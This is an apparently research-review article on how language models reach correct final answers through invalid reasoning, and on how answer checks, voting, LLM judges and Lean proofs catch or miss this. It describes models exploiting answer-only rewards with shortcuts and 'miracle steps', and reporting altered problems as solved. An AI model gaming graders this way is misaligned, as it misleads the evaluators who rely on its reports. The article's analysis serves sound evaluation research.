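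Ren and colleagues tested how often false steps and shortcuts occur in the same solutions. They gave solutions with correct answers to a model that looked only for false steps. The model found at least one false step in 53% of the 117 solutions without a shortcut, and found none in 15% of the 109 solutions with a shortcut. Some of these findings may be the model's mistakes. Still, the test shows that a count of false steps can't be used as a count of shortcuts. One study found false steps in 16% of correct answers and the other found shortcuts in 16%, but the match is a coincidence.

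The choice of questions probably also made lucky answers rarer in the physics study. Yeadon and colleagues started with 178 text-only questions and kept only the 144 exact-match ones to make guessing harder. They then removed questions that needed only recall. They had also corrected the reference answers, so a model couldn't get credit for reproducing a mistake in the original key. The prompt may have helped too, because it asked for one logical operation per step, with the algebra written out, which makes it harder to jump straight to a remembered formula.

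The graders in both studies may have missed flaws. The physicists and models who labeled the solutions for Yeadon and colleagues had access to the reference answer, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make subtle errors easier to overlook when the answer was right. The lead author also had to settle where the error was in 16 of the 24 flawed solutions.

Ren and colleagues' panel didn't see the answers, but it overlooked many of the shortcuts that physicists found. Using the physicists' labels to correct an earlier judge's results, the researchers estimate that three strong models took shortcuts in about 22% of physics solutions, not 13%. This estimate again includes solutions with wrong answers, so we can't use it to work out how much the 5% figure should rise.

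The low rate in physics may not hold for mathematics, where the panel flagged 21% of correct answers from comparable models. Some of the flagged solutions may be valid, though, like the one that found the six primes. Counting them would require rereading the flagged solutions and checking only whether each argument establishes its answer, regardless of the skill the problem was meant to test.

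## Repeated attempts, varied problems and training on correct answers

The audits mostly judged one solution per problem, but many published scores are based on several attempts. Under pass@k, a model gets credit for a problem if at least one of its k attempts ends in the correct answer. This is sensible when it is easy to tell which attempt succeeded, as when the answer is six primes that multiply to a given number. If the only check is a comparison with a reference answer, each extra attempt also gives the model another chance to reach the correct answer by luck.

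### At least one correct answer in k attempts

Suppose a solver never finds a valid solution to a problem, and each attempt reaches the correct answer by luck with probability g. All k attempts miss with probability (1 − g)^k, so the solver gets credit with probability

1 − (1 − g)^k

A blind guess at an integer from 0 to 999 has a probability g of 0.001 of being correct. The chance of at least one correct answer is 1% in ten attempts and 63% in 1,000. If a shortcut raises g to 0.15, the chance in ten attempts rises to 80%.

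Here g has to be the lucky rate for that particular problem. If a shortcut always works on 15% of the problems in a test and never on the rest, 0.15 is only an average over the test, and ten attempts at one problem provide no more evidence than one attempt.

The weak solver from the earlier table writes valid solutions 2% of the time and has a lucky rate of about 0.15 on every problem. Its accuracy is 17% with one attempt and 84% with ten, but the chance that at least one of the ten attempts is valid is only 18%.

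More attempts don't make an individual correct answer less trustworthy. Each attempt has the same chance of being valid and the same chance of reaching the correct answer by luck, so a randomly chosen correct attempt from this solver has a 0.12 probability of being valid, whether the solver made one attempt or a thousand.

Over a whole test, though, k changes which problems the correct answers come from. Take the earlier example of a model that validly solves 80% of the easier half of a test and gets 30% of the harder half right by a shortcut alone. With one attempt per problem, 27% of its correct answers are false positives. With ten attempts, it gets credit for nearly every problem in both halves. If a reader then inspects one correct attempt for each credited problem, 49% will be false positives, although the proportion of false positives among correct answers to any single problem has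 not changed.

Mang and colleagues measured this effect on a small model they had trained to produce correct answers. The model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the 2024 AIME problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. The figure fell to 26.7% when they also required Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept the solution.

Even the lower figure may be too high, because checking the reasoning reduces the lucky rate but doesn't eliminate it. Gemini accepted 9 (3%) of the 304 solutions that human annotators had identified as invalid. If 5% of a model's attempts at a problem are lucky and the judge accepts 3% of those, the probability that it accepts at least one in 1,024 attempts is almost 80%.

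The opposite policy is to give credit only if every attempt is correct. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (2026), Yang and Wang ran several models three times on 25 mechanics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time, so it would score 96% if one correct attempt were enough and 64% if all three had to be correct. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in every run. Requiring repeated success makes credit for lucky guesses much rarer, but a model can still get credit for using a shortcut that works every time.

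### Choosing one answer from many attempts

Getting a single answer from repeated attempts means choosing among them. A good method of choosing could make a correct answer more trustworthy than it would be from a random attempt. Wang and colleagues tested four methods on models from 2024, with up to 256 attempts per problem.

Best-of-N uses a second model to score each complete solution and selects the one with the highest score. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and selects the answer with the highest total. The other two methods, diverse verifier tree search and Monte Carlo tree search, build solutions step by step and use scores for partial solutions to decide which to continue.

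Human annotators then read the selected solutions. They counted skipped steps as defects, along with logical, conceptual and calculation errors, unless an error was harmless or the model had corrected it.

Accuracy generally rose with the number of attempts under all four methods, with or without the annotators' verdicts counted, but the gap between the two measures persisted. A scoring model that could reliably identify valid arguments should have narrowed it, at least on problems where some attempts were valid.

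Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, answered 25 of 90 AIME problems correctly with best-of-256, but 4 of those 25 solutions (16%) were false positives. The false-positive rate was higher for general-purpose models, even much larger ones, and rose with problem difficulty. Pass@N found many more correct answers than best-of-N, but its lead was much smaller after the annotators removed the false positives.

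These models are now old, but Wang and colleagues also tested a newer kind that reasons at length before writing up its solution. It got 69 of the 90 answers right, and the annotators found errors in only two of the write-ups. In both cases, the reasoning before the write-up was correct. Many of the other write-ups left out so much that the annotators had trouble checking them, so more of them may contain errors.

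### What agreement shows

Taking the most common answer from many attempts works well if correct derivations lead to the same answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. Suppose 40 out of 64 attempts at an AIME problem give the answer 468. Blind guessing can't plausibly explain this, because there are 1,000 possible answers and two random guesses would match only one time in a thousand. Agreement on "2" or "yes" is weaker evidence, since those are common guesses.

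Agreement between attempts doesn't rule out a shortcut they share. One problem in the study by Wang and colleagues is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|, given that f(x) = ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. A model assumed that f takes the values 1, −1 and 1 at x = 0, 1/2 and 1, which gives f(x) = 8x² − 8x + 1 and a total of 17. The model checked that this function satisfies the condition and gave 17 as the maximum, but the check shows only that 17 is possible.

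The missing part is a short proof that the total can't exceed 17. For any quadratic f(x) = ax² + bx + c, a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(1/2), b = 4f(1/2) − 3f(0) − f(1) and c = f(0). Since the three values of f lie between −1 and 1, |a| and |b| are at most 8 and |c| is at most 1, so |a| + |b| + |c| is at most 17. Dozens of attempts could omit this argument and still agree on 17, because it is natural to guess that f should alternate between −1 and 1.

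A shared shortcut can also mislead a vote. If 20% of attempts validly derive the right answer, 50% take the same shortcut and the rest give scattered answers, the shortcut's answer will almost always win a large vote. If that answer is correct, 71% of the attempts that reach it (50 of every 70) are still invalid. If it is wrong, it outvotes the valid solutions, and collecting more attempts makes that outcome more likely.

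Different models can also share a gap. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly only with invalid solutions, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with invalid solutions. o4-mini answered 25 correctly, 12 of them with invalid solutions, though its very brief write-ups may account for some of the 12. The problems were deliberately chosen to be unfavourable, so these rates don't apply to ordinary problems.

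In one of these problems, rectangles ABCD and EFGH have D, E, C and F on a line and A, D, H and G on a circle, and the task is to find CE. None of the models considered that the points on the line could be in a different order. The listed order gives CE = 104, but the same measurements also fit the order D, F, C, E, which gives CE = 80. The person who wrote the reference answer presumably made the same assumption as the models, so neither a vote nor the answer key would reveal the oversight.

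### Changing the numbers in a problem

Another way to test a solver is to pose several versions of the same problem with different numbers and give credit only if all the answers are right. A solver that guesses each answer independently with a success rate of 0.1 gets all three versions of a problem right with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. A memorised answer won't earn credit either, unless the solver has memorised the answer to every version.

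Testing solvers on several versions of a problem does not catch a shortcut that works on every version. Suppose 30% of invalid solvers use such a shortcut and the others guess, with a 0.1 chance of being right on each version. The chance that an invalid solver answers correctly is 0.37 for one version and still 0.30 for three versions, almost all of it from the shortcut. In the quadratic problem, for example, changing the limits from ±1 to ±5 multiplies the correct answer by 5, and the unproved guess gives 85, which is again correct.

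The choice of which numbers to change therefore matters. In an example from Mang and colleagues, a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Applying the process twice returns any point to its original position, so the answer is also (−7, −1). A model tried to work backwards but counted each reflection or move as a whole application, so it undid two applications instead of six. It still got the right answer because two and six are both even.

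Changing the final point or the upward distance would never expose this mistake. Changing six applications to nine or twelve wouldn't either, because the model would undo three instead of nine, or four instead of twelve, which doesn't change whether the number is odd or even. With seven applications, it would answer (7, −1) instead of (7, 3). Someone who wants to catch shortcuts has to think about which ones are likely and choose numbers for which they fail.

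For their mechanics test, Yang and Wang used a program to draw the numbers for five versions of each of five types of problem. The program kept a version only if every textbook shortcut they had listed got at least one of the required quantities wrong by more than 10%. Asking for several quantities helped expose the shortcuts. In a trial problem about a curved strip that snaps under a load, one shortcut came within 0.3% of the critical force but was off by 68% on the bending moment at the clamp.

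The 14 tested models solved between 0 and all 25 of these problems. Most of the wrong answers from models in the middle of that range were recognisable results of the listed shortcuts. With less carefully chosen numbers, some of those attempts might have been marked correct.

### Making a problem impossible

Yang and Wang also paired 30 solvable problems with versions made unsolvable by changing one number or assumption. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Under the given loads, its left end rises by 3.49 mm. The solvable version includes a gauge reading that agrees with this, but in the unsolvable version the gauge shows the end 2.84 mm below its original position. A solver that applies a procedure without examining the problem will produce numbers for both.

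The prompt included no warning that a problem might be flawed, but each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if it ended with "cannot solve" or gave no answer. Three recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, were given 90 impossible problems between them and failed to reject 12.

In all 12 failures, the reply pointed out the flaw, according to AI raters who didn't know which model had written it. Eleven of the replies then answered a corrected problem, usually by ignoring the gauge, and reported the original as solved. An engineer who read the whole reply would see that the problem had been changed, but a program that read only the status would record the original as solved.

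Other models failed in ways that raise more concern about their reasoning. Sonnet 5 rejected only 3 of the 30 impossible problems. In 14 cases, it ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 ordinary problems but rejected only 7 of the impossible ones, whereas GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28. Opus 4.8 would seem slightly better from the solvable problems alone, but those scores don't show how differently the two models treat a faulty premise.

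Each pair needs its solvable version as a control. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8, but it also rejected 14 solvable ones. Its stated reason was always the difficulty of calculating by hand.

Rejection rates were also unstable. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three early runs, but only 12 in another run soon afterwards with the same prompt. When the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason, it rejected all 30. A low rejection rate may therefore partly reflect how the model was asked to answer. With the new format, however, some models solved fewer of the solvable versions. Sonnet 5.5, for example, solved 25 instead of 29.

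### Training on correct answers

Final-answer grading is also a way to train models. In reinforcement learning of this kind, a model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and the training makes the rewarded attempts more likely in future. Invalid solutions with correct answers receive the full reward. Their share of the total reward is

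(1 − v)·g / A

The share of reward that goes to invalid solutions equals the share of correct answers that are false positives. For the weak solver with v = 0.02 and g ≈ 0.15, that share is 88%. If the model never writes a valid solution to a problem, all the reward for that problem goes to invalid solutions.

As a simplified example, suppose that in each round of training, the model learns to reproduce the mix of solutions that led to its correct answers in the previous round. At the start, 2% of its solutions are valid, 29% are shortcuts that give the correct answer half the time, and the rest are blind guesses that are correct 0.1% of the time.

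| Rounds of training | Valid solutions | Shortcuts | Accuracy | Invalid share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 29% | 17% | 88% |
| 1 | 12% | 88% | 56% | 79% |
| 2 | 21% | 79% | 61% | 65% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 68% | 48% |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 76% | 31% |

The first round triples the model's use of shortcuts, because they produce correct answers far more often than guesses do. The share of valid solutions grows in every round, because they produce correct answers twice as often as shortcuts. If the shortcut always worked on the training problems, shortcuts and valid solutions would earn the same reward per attempt. The model would then reach almost 100% accuracy after one round, but its share of valid solutions would stay at about 6% in every later round.

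In real training, what a model learns on one problem affects how it approaches others, so a shortcut that is rewarded on problems it can't solve may spread to problems it could have solved properly.

### What models trained this way produce

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open models trained with rewards for correct final answers. Its dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes 146 problems with a final answer. Graduate students with mathematics competition experience judged the reasoning, and other annotators reviewed their verdicts.

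| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning (high-school olympiads) | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Half of the correct answers therefore came without sound reasoning. Of the 88 attempts that lacked it, 59 still reached the right answer, which is a lucky rate of 0.67. A solution counted as sound only if every step followed from the previous ones, so some of the unsound solutions were probably nearly complete arguments with a gap. This would help explain the high rate.

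Guo and colleagues take their results as a sign that rewarding correct answers encourages shortcuts. This is plausible, but they didn't test any models before this training or any trained in another way. The models might have reasoned even worse without this training.

The results show a problem with reusing model solutions as training data. Developers often keep the solutions with correct answers and train another model on them. If these solutions had been filtered this way, half of the ones kept would have been unsound. For the OpenMathReasoning problems, the paper's text gives 57.7% as the unsound share, but its table gives 57.7% as the sound share, so the unsound share is 42.3%.

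In a small comparison of training methods by Wang and colleagues, a model trained only with rewards for correct answers had 7 false positives among 27 correct answers, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had 4 among 25. This difference could easily be due to chance. The two models were also trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show the same model before and after reward training.

### Miracle steps and rubric rewards

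Mang and colleagues studied what they call miracle steps, in which a failing argument suddenly produces the correct result. In one example, a model sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and in the next line writes x = 73, which is correct.

In the researchers' earlier test, where the model answered without any working, its 64 leading candidates included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of false positive. This fits the idea that the model recalls an answer and jumps to it when its derivation fails. But the researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Problems whose answers are easier to estimate could produce the same difference. Repeating the test with changed numbers would help distinguish the two explanations, because a memorised answer would then be wrong.

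They then trained a second copy of the same base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a different reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem, and a small model was trained to score solutions against these rubrics. Its score replaced the reward for a correct answer. The share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one accepted solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% with answer rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

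The human annotators' verdicts are less dramatic:

| Reward used in training | Correct answers read | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 403 | 251 | 152 |
| Rubric score | 457 | 304 | 153 |

The rubric-trained model wrote 53 more valid solutions than the other model and the same number of invalid ones. Invalid solutions accounted for 33% of its correct answers, compared with 38% for the other model. Some of its invalid solutions may have had milder faults than the other model's. The researchers report a rise from 67 to 118 in errors that don't affect the answer, and suggest that longer solutions offer more chances for small slips.

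The 71% fall in miracle steps may also be overstated. The count excludes solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, and the second model's training rewarded high rubric scores. The count could therefore miss more of the second model's miracle steps than of the other model's.

### Can answer rewards improve reasoning?

Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding only correct answers also raises the rate of correct reasoning. They measure this with CoT-Pass@K, which gives credit for a problem only if at least one of K attempts has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning.)

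A valid solution nearly always earns the reward, while an invalid one earns it with probability g. As long as g is clearly below 1, valid solutions earn more on average, so training should make them more common. In the simplified calculation above, they rise from 2% to 52% in four rounds without anyone checking the reasoning.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Wen and colleagues ask whether training makes valid solutions more common. The results of Guo and colleagues show how many correct answers still come from invalid solutions after training. The increase in valid solutions and the share of false positives can both be high, as in the third round of the calculation, where the model writes seventeen times as many valid solutions as at the start but 48% of its correct answers are still false positives. Mang and colleagues test whether another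 reward would have worked better. Answer rewards could improve reasoning and still be worse than rubric rewards.

A disagreement would remain if valid solutions became rarer in some models during answer-only training. To find out, researchers could save copies of one model before, during and after training, and have people grade a random sample of single attempts from each without knowing which copy produced them. Single attempts are better here than a large K, because a judge's occasional mistakes accumulate over many attempts. The graders should report the valid share and the lucky rate separately, including on new problems whose numbers make the known shortcuts fail. If training mainly spreads shortcuts, accuracy will rise much less on those problems than on the training problems.

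## How reliable checks of the reasoning are

A process check is any inspection of the reasoning itself, whether by a person, a model or a formal proof checker. It is another imperfect test after the final answer. It sometimes passes invalid solutions and sometimes flags valid ones, so its result changes the probability that a solution is valid but doesn't make it certain either way.

### What a pass or a flag is worth

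Let p be the probability that a solution with a correct answer is valid, before anyone checks its reasoning. The miss rate, m, is the fraction of invalid solutions that the check passes. The false-alarm rate, f, is the fraction of valid solutions that it flags. By Bayes' theorem,

P(valid | pass) = p·(1 − f) / (p·(1 − f) + (1 − p)·m)

P(valid | flag) = p·f / (p·f + (1 − p)·(1 − m))

The panel of model judges in Ren and colleagues' audit missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that experts had confirmed (39%) and flagged 32 of the 190 solutions that experts considered clean (17%). Suppose a check has the same error rates, and 85% of a model's correct answers come with valid solutions. Out of 1,000 correct answers, the check would pass about 707 valid solutions and 58 invalid ones, so a pass would raise the probability of validity from 85% to about 92%. It would also flag about 143 valid solutions and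 92 invalid ones, so about 61% of the flagged solutions would be valid.

If a grader flags 5% of valid solutions and passes 5% of invalid ones, a pass raises the probability that a solution is valid to about 99%. But 23% of the solutions the grader flags are valid, because valid solutions far outnumber invalid ones.

These calculations take error rates measured on all solutions and apply them to solutions with correct answers. Invalid solutions may be harder to catch when the answer is right, because the result doesn't look suspicious. Ren and colleagues' expert-labelled sample also included a disproportionate number of solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, so it has too many easily spotted shortcuts and sound solutions that look dubious. In an ordinary sample, the panel would probably miss more than 39% of the shortcuts and flag fewer than 17% of the sound solutions.

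The panel's reliability also varied by subject. The counts below are the ones that fit the paper's percentages, and the last two columns again start from 85%.

| Subject | Shortcuts missed | Clean solutions flagged | Probability valid after a pass | Probability valid after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 of 45 | 9 of 53 | 95% | 56% |
| Physics | 11 of 26 | 7 of 72 | 92% | 49% |
| Chemistry | 18 of 32 | 16 of 65 | 88% | 76% |

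In chemistry the panel's verdict hardly changes the probability. A judge often has to calculate the composition of rival compounds to see that a solver has guessed a compound, and Ren and colleagues found that better instructions couldn't make up for a judge's inability to do these calculations. In one mathematics solution, the solver claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number was 23² × 1867. The expert found the factors by doing the arithmetic, while an early version of the judge accepted the claim. The judge also made the opposite kind of mistake, such as treating a complete analysis of cases as brute-force search.

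Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If two graders with 5% error rates both pass a solution, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that it is valid rises from 85% to 99.95%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second pass adds no evidence. A majority vote limited the effect of GPT-5.2's strictness, which led it to flag 46% of a shared sample when Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each flagged about 26%. But the judges shared many errors, and replacing Claude with a weaker model made the panel agree less with the experts.

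### How often human graders are wrong

The 5% error rate comes from the Open Proof Corpus. Two judges graded about a tenth of its proofs, and Dekoninck and colleagues report that they agreed on 90.4% of these. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, then

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.904

and e is about 0.05.

Judges with similar training probably overlook some of the same errors, so assuming that their mistakes are independent probably underestimates how often they are wrong. Suppose that every judge makes the same mistake on 4% of proofs, and that their mistakes on the rest are independent. Each judge would then be wrong about 9% of the time, with the same 90.4% agreement.

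A single error rate also doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. Most of the judges' disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus are incorrect, so if overlooked errors were the only mistakes, the judges would miss about 9% of incorrect proofs and never flag a correct one. A pass would then raise the probability that a solution is valid from 85% to about 98%, and every flagged solution would be invalid. The 23% figure above is therefore quite sensitive to how the 5% error rate splits between misses and false alarms.

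Language models can grade this kind of proof about as well as people. On 292 proofs, GPT-5's verdict matched the human label 89.3% of the time, and the majority of five verdicts matched it 90.8% of the time. Two humans agree about as often. Some of the human labels are also wrong, so 90.8% understates GPT-5's accuracy. If 5% of the labels are wrong and GPT-5's mistakes are independent of those errors, GPT-5 is right about 95% of the time.

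Not every model judges proofs well. GPT-4.1 judged 61.4% of the 292 proofs correctly, but rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, because only 36% of them were correct. Models also tended to do worse when judging their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, its lowest score on any model's proofs.

About 84% of the problems in the corpus are at high-school level, so these results don't show that people or models can grade frontier science equally well. Ren and colleagues' panel agreed with experts 75% of the time on harder problems, but it was also answering a different question, and the experts may have made some of the mistakes.

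### What happens when judges see the reference answer

Giving a judge the reference answer seems sensible because it adds information about the problem. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on their 237 physics solutions. They had eight models try to find the first false step in each solution, with no reference answer, an answer described as unverified, or an answer described as known to be correct. The instructions included a warning that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

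The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of clean solutions that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight models averaged 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one.

Almost all of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share of flawed solutions flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). Balanced accuracy on solutions with correct answers rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597.

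A judge can tell that a solution with a wrong answer is flawed by comparing its answer with the reference answer, without checking the reasoning. A rule that flags a solution only when the two answers differ scores 0.888 on this dataset, well above the average judge with the same information, but it catches none of the 24 errors in solutions with correct answers.

The formulas can use error rates measured on solutions with correct answers, rather than rates from other solutions. With no reference answer, the average judge flagged 52% of the solutions with a false step and 35% of the clean ones. With a certified answer, it flagged 44% and 24%. In either case, if a solution has an 85% probability of containing no false step, a pass from the judge raises that to only about 88%.

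This matters less to anyone who cares only whether the argument establishes its answer, because the researchers found a serious flaw in the supporting argument in only two of the 24 solutions. The average judge flagged those two 88% of the time without the reference answer and 56% of the time with it. That drop would be alarming if it held in a larger sample, but two solutions are too few to tell.

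In a further experiment, Yeadon and colleagues took 82 solutions with wrong answers and gave seven of the judges each solution's own answer as the reference, telling them it was known to be correct. The judges flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true reference answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no reference answer. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact location of the first error without any reference answer. With the false answer, the judges passed the solution in 98 of these cases, compared with only two when they had the true answer.

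In the opposite experiment, the researchers gave the judges 50 clean solutions and told them that a different, wrong answer was correct. The flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge claimed to find a mistake in an intermediate step, though the researchers had labeled none.

False reference answers also misled stronger judges. Without a reference answer, Fable 5 had the best balanced accuracy and flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions. It flagged only 19% when given a false reference answer that matched the solution's. It is reasonable to trust a solution more after learning that its answer is correct, but answer keys contain errors, as the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam showed. If a model reproduces a mistake in the key, the answer check passes the solution, and a judge given the same key is less likely to catch the error.

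Anyone measuring how well a judge checks reasoning should therefore include a condition that hides the reference answer, and report results separately for solutions with correct final answers. In ordinary grading, a program can compare the final answers while the judge reads the solution without seeing the reference answer, as in Ren and colleagues' audit.

### Judges that work out the answer themselves

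Hiding the reference answer helps less if the problem is easy enough for the judge to solve. Sun and colleagues studied this with a dataset called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR). They took school and contest problems with sound solutions and introduced flaws without changing the answer. They removed a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one, like the solution about toy vehicles. Models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

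The nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also gave the right kind of grade to at least 90.5% of sound solutions and at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. On the VAIR solutions, their accuracy ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested six models and reported a drop in accuracy of up to 49 percentage points between solving problems and grading VAIR solutions. The maximum drop is 73 points in the revised version, which added o1, a model from 2024.

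All VAIR solutions have correct answers, so these miss rates apply to flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. GPT-5 passed 48% of the flawed solutions. If a solution has an 85% chance of being valid, a pass from GPT-5 would raise that to at most 92%, even if GPT-5 never flagged a valid solution. For Fable 5, which passed 17%, the limit is 97%. These limits assume that real flaws are about as hard to notice as the artificial ones.

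Some of the flaws matter less than others. One shuffled solution, about a man watching a 52-hour show, begins by adding 22 and 11 hours and only later explains where those numbers come from. GPT-5.4 gave it full marks, though it called the order "not ideal". This counted as a failure because the grading instructions said that such solutions were flawed. But the solution contains every calculation, and a reader could reorder the steps into a complete argument. The models were much better at detecting circular arguments, which are a worse flaw. The overall scores therefore probably exaggerate how readily these models accept arguments that don't establish their answers.

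The gap between solving problems and grading solutions was much smaller for people than for models. A group of 195 US adults solved 81% of problems and graded 75% of VAIR solutions correctly. They worked only on grade-school problems, whereas the models also graded harder ones, so the comparison slightly favours people. The adults did little better than chance at noticing a missing step.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they overlook flaws because they often solve the problem first, see that the answer agrees, and then excuse or ignore errors in the steps. To test this, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four smaller models had accepted and increased the final number by one. Depending on the model, between 51% and 87% of the verdicts changed. Some of this is good grading, because a wrong final answer is a new mistake. But when the researchers altered only the models'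 internal representation of the answer, the models' written reasons also changed from excuses for flawed steps to objections to them, so the correct answer had evidently made the models more lenient.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

A persuasive tone or a correct final answer has no effect on a formal proof checker such as Lean. Lean requires both the claim and the proof to be in its own language, and its checking program, the kernel, applies only fixed rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the claim follows from its stated assumptions and Lean's basic axioms, barring a bug in the kernel.

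A grader has to rule out two ways around Lean's proof check. Lean's placeholder "sorry" lets a file with an unfinished proof compile, and an author can declare new axioms, including the claim to be proved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, accepts a proof only if it relies on neither "sorry" nor any other forbidden axiom.

For a claim stated in Lean, the miss rate is therefore close to zero. The false-alarm rate can still be high, because a solver with a valid argument may be unable to write it in Lean. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of a set of undergraduate contest problems, while the best formal prover they considered solved less than 19% of the full collection. Suppose a check passes no invalid solutions and only a quarter of the valid ones. A pass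 is then conclusive, but a failure lowers the probability of validity only from 85% to 81%. Provers have improved a great deal since then, so a failure on contest problems is now stronger evidence that the solution is invalid.

A Lean proof doesn't show that a separate solution in ordinary language is valid. A model could write a flawed solution for a human reader and then prove the same result in Lean with a different argument. The written solution would still be invalid, even though the result is certain.

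### Whether the formal statement matches the problem

The kernel checks a proof of the formal statement it receives, so somebody has to make sure that this statement matches the problem. For the functional equation from the 2002 olympiad, Lean would accept a proof that every function f(x) = kx satisfies it, but a faithful formal statement says that f satisfies it if and only if f(x) = kx for some constant k. With the weaker statement, a solver who only tests simple forms can obtain a formally verified proof without showing that no other functions satisfy the equation. For the same reason, *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) instructs judges to mark down formal statements that say only that an answer has the required properties and not that it is the smallest or largest.

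*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses an example from analysis, the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is closed and bounded.) The formal version has to include the condition that the set isn't empty, which the informal statement leaves implicit. Without that condition the claim is false, so Lean would reject every attempt to prove it, however good the solver's argument. In another faulty version, the claim is that for every point y in the set there is a point x with f(x) at least as large as f(y). This is true of any function, since x can be y itself, so Lean would accept a one-line proof that does nothing to establish the original theorem.

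Mistranslations are common when models write the formal statements. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap*, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites another dataset, FormalMATH, where a check of meaning rejected 60.7% of the statements that had compiled. Both figures depend on the translator and on how strict the check is, so neither is a general error rate, but they do show that compiling is weak evidence of a faithful translation.

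Experts make these mistakes too. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 unfaithful statements so far. Sometimes the original text was at fault. Attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems showed that the published question needed several extra conditions. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translation on 227 textbook statements and found that 18 were false as written or had lost some of their context. A faithful translation of a false statement can't be proved, so these cases resemble problems with a wrong reference answer.

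The most direct safeguard is to compare the formal statement with the original clause by clause. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, has its model match each clause of the original to the part of the formal statement that expresses it, then look for anything extra, such as an added assumption. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) instructs the model to leave a hard proof unfinished instead of weakening the claim. Both methods rely on a model's reading of ordinary language, so they bring back some of the unreliability that the formal proof was supposed to remove.

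*Formal Conjectures* combines human review with tests. Contributors prove simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as expected, and automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the statements. When a prover quickly settles a famous open problem, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the statement.

It also helps if someone other than the solver writes the formal statement. When a claimed counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps, appeared in 2026, the collection already contained a formal version of the conjecture. A formal disproof of that version confirmed the counterexample, and the solver could not have chosen an easier claim because the statement was already written.

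When a question asks for a value, the collection leaves a blank, and the solver must fill it in and prove that the value is right. Someone still has to read what the solver entered, because a solver asked for the smallest n with some property could enter "the smallest n with that property". If such an n exists, this answer is correct and easy to prove, but it doesn't give the number.

A test can avoid translation by posing its problems in a formal language. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, do this with a language for logical proofs that is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. Their program finds the first real error in each proof and tolerates minor slips in notation. They found that models often write a faulty step that they would reject if they saw it on its own. But because the problems are purely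 abstract, the test can't show whether a model's solution to a physics or geometry problem is valid.

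## When grading the answer is enough

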